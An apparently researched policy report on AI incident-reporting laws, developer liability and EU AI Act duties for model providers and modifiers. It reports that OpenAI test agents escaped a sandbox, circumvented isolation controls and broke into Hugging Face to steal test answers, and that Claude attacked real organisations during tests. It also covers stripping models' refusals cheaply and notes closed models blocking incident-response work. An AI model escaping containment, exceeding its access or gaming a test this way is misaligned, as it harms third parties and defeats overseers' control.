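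On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York's 72-hour deadline might then stay in force alongside a slower federal deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require companies to report more kinds of incident. It adds that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

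The technology industry wants one national standard, largely because companies find it expensive to follow different rules in different states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that states need to be able to respond to new risks. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on their powers, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The cost argument is weaker for incident reporting than for most rules, because the current state laws cover few companies and require very short reports. Both states can also let companies meet the reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

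### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the reporting rules are. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. It had switched off their classifiers and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the models, apparently without being told to, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

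Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The company fixed the vulnerability, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It also advised users to change their access tokens and gave an address for reporting security concerns.

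| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 July | The main attack begins; OpenAI gives the earlier date and Hugging Face the later |
| 13 July | The attack ends, by Hugging Face's account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed report, and OpenAI says that outside experts are reviewing the incident |
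| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI released the details gradually and under pressure. On 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date, while researchers and executives across the industry were asking for more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI staff later revealed that the activity leading up to the break-in had started in May, so there may have been warning signs well before July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely.

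During its own investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, which meant giving the agents real attack commands and malicious code. The closed models it tried first unexpectedly blocked those requests, so Hugging Face ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

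Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a suitable model tested and ready before they need one. The problem was real, though the advice also suits Hugging Face's business because it distributes open-weight models. Closed-model developers could reduce the problem by approving incident responders in advance for access with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the companies concerned.

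### Whether OpenAI had to report

Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group LawAI, concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and New York's was not in force. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only part of the definition that could have applied was the rule about models that deceive their developers.

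That rule applies only if all its conditions are met. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide their actions. The exception for tests designed to produce deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not expect an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since a break-in that does limited harm is far less serious than mass injury.

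OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), strengthens part of the case for reporting. In it, the company acknowledges that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. This is good evidence that the models subverted those controls, but weaker evidence of deception, and it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

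A duty to report would probably have changed little in this case. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on 13 July, California's deadline would have been 28 July, a week after OpenAI told the public. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 16 July, so officials could have learned of the incident sooner if that law had been in force. In both states, OpenAI's first report could have contained less than its public statement did.

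The voluntary federal review would not have helped either, even if it had been running, because it takes place before a company releases a model, and OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype that did most of the damage. Hugging Face, as the victim and a host, had no duty under the state AI laws, but it was the first to disclose the incident publicly.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody has been hurt. They also want reports of surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, including events involving models that are not public. They mainly argue that officials often need a report to work out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, so it makes little sense to require proof of this first. To limit the burden, they suggest that a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and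 a full report afterwards. Their case for reporting is particularly strong for theft, because a company can recognise that its weights have been stolen much more easily than it can establish that a model meant to deceive it.

The government has so far responded with another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls to stop models from hacking or otherwise misbehaving, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

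In early December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the meeting with administration officials. Under the accord, each company will have people responsible for checking its controls, which could help prevent another break-in like the one in July. But the accord does not bind companies that have not signed it, including Moonshot and Z.AI.

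The FTC may be able to use consumer protection law to obtain information that the AI reporting laws did not require. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives.

### Negligence when someone else causes the harm

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave existing liability law in place. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue for violations, and it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Anyone hurt by a modified model would therefore have to rely on ordinary law, usually by suing for negligence under rules that vary by state.

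Suppose a criminal downloads a published model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family would have a clear claim against the criminal, who may be impossible to find. To win against the model's developer, the family would generally have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, acted carelessly, and caused the death by doing so.

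Each step would be difficult. Courts are usually reluctant to make one party responsible for controlling strangers, though they are more willing when the defendant's own actions created the danger. To show carelessness, the family could point out that OpenAI tested an altered copy of gpt-oss before release and ask why the developer had not done the same with its model. If the developer had run such a test, it could cite it as evidence of care, but the family could use a bad result to show that the developer knew of the danger when it published the model.

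Causation may be the biggest obstacle. If the criminal could have done the same thing with another free model, the developer could argue that its release made no difference. It could also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the link between the release and the death. That second argument is weaker when the crime was exactly the danger that made the release careless. Developers have known for years that people remove refusals from published models.

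The family might have a simpler case against a modifier who advertised the altered copy for attacks, but that person could be anonymous or have no money. A host has money, but federal law protects websites from many claims over what their users post, though it is unclear whether this protection would cover model weights. A business that lost only revenue in the attack could find it harder to recover anything, since many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

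No American court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for harm that a third party caused with a modified copy of its model. Lawsuits over what a company's own chatbot told its users raise a different question, because the company still controlled the model. The Hugging Face break-in also differs, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had switched off their usual safeguards. A negligence claim over the break-in would not have to account for a third party's crime between OpenAI's conduct and the harm.

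The administration is still considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. It has assigned the question to the new Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group could make recommendations, but judges would still have to decide what a developer owes to people hurt by copies of its model that it no longer controls.

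## The European Union's rules for providers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act requires more of frontier developers than the California and New York laws do, and some of its duties last as long as a model is in use. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", a legal role that usually stays with the developer. People who modify a published model rarely become its provider, even if they remove its safeguards.

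### Who counts as the provider

A provider is a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The model can be free, as long as the release is part of a commercial activity. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the EU's executive, the European Commission, interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

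The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters can reach that figure, which is a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws.

When a developer uploads its model to Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not Hugging Face. The developer's location doesn't matter, so Moonshot and Z.AI have the same duties for models they offer to Europeans as a company in Paris would.

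A developer can avoid the provider role by clearly ruling out any use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on duties for a model it did not train. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 allows anyone to use the model, so Moonshot has not ruled out use in the EU.

### What systemic risk adds

A provider's basic duties are mostly paperwork. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation could help a deployer choose suitable safeguards, but it doesn't oblige anyone to repair them.

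The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if its abilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then:

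- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can try to avoid the duties by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards make an advanced model safe. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

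### Which exemptions open models keep

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, they lose all three exemptions and have the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

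Many open-weight models would not qualify for the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's original LLaMA licence would have failed because it allowed only research. K3's licence would probably fail too, because it requires large hosts to enter a separate agreement.

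It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 meets the licence condition. The Commission allows licence terms that restrict dangerous uses, if they are proportionate and do not unfairly single anyone out. Z.AI's security review serves a safety purpose, but it applies only to hosts with very high revenue, whatever they do with the model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence and should easily meet the condition.

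The Commission also lets providers check who is downloading a model without losing the exemptions. A developer can therefore add reasonable safety terms and keep its open-source status, although it may need legal advice on which terms are reasonable.

### Duties after the weights are public

The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's "lifecycle". In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins with the first large training run and continues through release and use. Any further training by the same provider is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

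GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, so on this reading they are one model. If that model has systemic risk, Z.AI would have had to revise its risk assessment for GLM-5.2 as further training more than doubled the model's score for exploiting flaws.

The guidelines do not specify when a published model's lifecycle ends, and people may keep running copies for decades. They do require measures to be effective, adequate and proportionate. A provider could reasonably be expected to test its published model against new attacks, keep the documentation up to date, warn users and offer a repaired version, but not to change copies on other people's computers.

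*Beyond the Binary* explains that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks, because these models are hard to monitor once released. This approach is realistic, but it makes the decision to publish a model even more important.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to ask a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. For a closed model, this is the kind of statutory power the US government lacked when it used export law against Fable 5. A recall of an open model would affect only the developer's own download page and service.

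### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who alters another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the alteration took more than a third as many computing operations as training the original. The Commission's FAQ still included this test in April 2026. Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to July 2026, but this looks like an error for July 2025.

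If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train an open-weight model. A modifier would become a provider by using more than 2 × 10²⁵. Now suppose someone removes the model's refusals by training it on 10 million tokens of text. The guidelines give a common approximation for the operations this takes:

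C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission gives the formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and people usually adapt the formula by counting only these active parameters. The table assumes 30 billion active parameters.

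| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Given | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of the original | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Removing the refusals | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The modifier has used about one eleven-millionth of the threshold compute. Even if the model were as large as Kimi K3 and the modifier counted all 2.8 trillion parameters, the same training would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, still less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. With 30 billion active parameters, the modifier would need to train on about 111 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

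Removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than the one-third test requires, and the Financial Times did it in under ten minutes. People who upload copies without safeguards to Hugging Face will therefore almost never count as providers under that test. Many would have a second defence, because a hobbyist who shares a model for free may not be engaged in a commercial activity.

The compute threshold is only an indicator, however. Removing the refusals from a model that can help build weapons arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal, however little compute it takes. The Commission could use this argument against someone who sold such a copy, since it promises to assess each case individually. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes the threshold as if it were the whole test and tells developers that most fine-tuning falls below it. A modifier who stayed below the threshold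 could fairly complain if the Commission then disregarded it.

The Commission chose a high threshold because, it argues, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the developer should foresee smaller modifications. Removing an open model's refusals is among the most predictable changes, so the developer's own risk assessment ought to cover it, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

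A much lower threshold would not solve the problem, because it would bring in thousands of people who fine-tune models for translation or customer service. The duties would be a poor fit for most of them. Requiring a student to protect weights that anyone can download, for example, would achieve nothing. A narrower rule against deliberately distributing dangerous models without safeguards would make more sense, but the guidelines don't contain one.

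When someone merges models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them towards the new model's total, but it does not make clear whether that compute also counts as part of the modification. If it does, someone who merged two large models could become a provider even if they used very little compute themselves.

The hospital group that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters would fall far below the threshold. It might still have duties for the system it built around the model, but in July the EU postponed the start of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

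The same July changes banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of children or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of computing power and also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Weights alone may not count as a system, but a web page that runs an altered image model probably would.

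### The Code of Practice on security and incidents

The Act sets out duties in broad terms, and a company can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show how it meets them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

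Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker their defences should stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased weights and defences against insiders among the measures that follow. According to the security association ASIS International, the insider measures require a company to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The company must also run models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. Because each company sets its own goal, two signatories could aim for quite different levels on RAND's scale.

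The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, and it is hard to compare models fairly when developers choose their own tests. Each release of a stronger open-weight model also extends the exemption to more closed models. Moonshot's release of K3, for example, may have ended other companies' duty to guard models less capable than K3. The commitment also ends for any model once its developer publishes the weights.

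The European rules on stolen weights are much clearer than the American ones. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident even if nobody has been hurt, and includes cases where the model copies its own weights out. The law firm BCLP gives the reporting deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days when a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The five-day limit comes from the Code. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code could argue for a little longer.

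In the earlier example of a theft discovered on a Monday, a signatory would have until Saturday to tell the AI Office. Other incidents may be harder to classify, and the law firm Latham & Watkins found the Code's reporting criteria unclear.

The Code also requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The company must describe the assignments in its safety framework and give the people assigned enough staff, money, information and computing power.

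A developer that properly assigned responsibilities under the Code could avoid the problem in the hospital example, where every employee did their job but nobody replaced the model. The Code cannot prevent that problem at the hospitals, because it assigns responsibilities only within the company that provides the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The provider duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models, ask for changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

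The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of the requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named, and concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some of these companies may publish open weights, but there is no public sign of action against any developer over the safeguards of an open-weight model.

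The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. The Act gives those companies the right to complain about a provider. A European business that reported a flaw in K3 to Moonshot and heard nothing could now complain to the AI Office.

The best-known inquiry concerns the agents that escaped from tests in the summer. One incident was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three more, in which Claude attacked real organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had set up the environment wrongly, giving Claude access to the real internet. Claude then got into the organisations' systems through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

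The Commission sent both companies questions in October and had their replies by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. Three months after OpenAI's announcement, it was still asking for the number of incidents, which suggests that any earlier reports had not given it a full picture.

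On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Neither company has received a penalty.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to a model still being tested, because the Act exempts research done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

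Based on its view of the lifecycle, the Commission could also argue that if OpenAI built its unreleased prototype from the same first training run as a model it was already selling, the two count as one model and the duty to manage its risks already applied. OpenAI could reply that the break-in ended in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

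The AI Act lets the Commission punish a provider but does not set out who must compensate an injured person. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers some compensation claims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal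 data files. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover lost revenue.

A company might adapt a free, open general-purpose model into a new product that summarises doctors' notes, and sell it to clinics in 2027. If a patient is injured because a summary leaves out an allergy, the patient can claim against the company without showing where its testing went wrong. The company is still liable for its product if the fault was already in the free model.

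Makers of free and open-source software are exempt if they develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project would normally qualify. Moonshot would have a weaker case because it gives away weights while selling access to the same model and charging large hosts. Courts will also have to decide whether a file of weights is itself software or only becomes part of a product when someone builds it into one.

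The directive gives software makers a reason to keep repairing safeguards. A manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it supplied the product, but not if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply a security update that was within its control. Its position is much stronger if it offered the update and the customer did not install it. A developer of open weights would therefore have good reason to publish a fix and announce it widely.

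Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The definition does not depend on computing power, so a company that used little of it to remove a model's refusals and then sold the result could be liable as a manufacturer, even though it would have no obligations as a provider under the one-third test.

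A change must be unforeseen to count as substantial. If a careful developer writes in its risk assessment that people will remove the model's refusals, a modifier who does so could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. Courts may avoid this result by distinguishing between predicting misuse and planning for a legitimate change, but none has yet ruled on the point.

If a criminal used an altered model to shut down a hospital and someone died, the family might find the directive easier to use than American negligence law. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the harm is no less liable because a third party also contributed. The family would still have to show that the model was already defective when the developer released it. A hobbyist who had shared the altered copy for free would probably be exempt.

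The new rules do not apply retroactively to Fable 5, K3 or GLM-5.3 as their developers released them in 2026. Claims over those releases still fall under the previous directive, which dates from 1985 and does not mention software.
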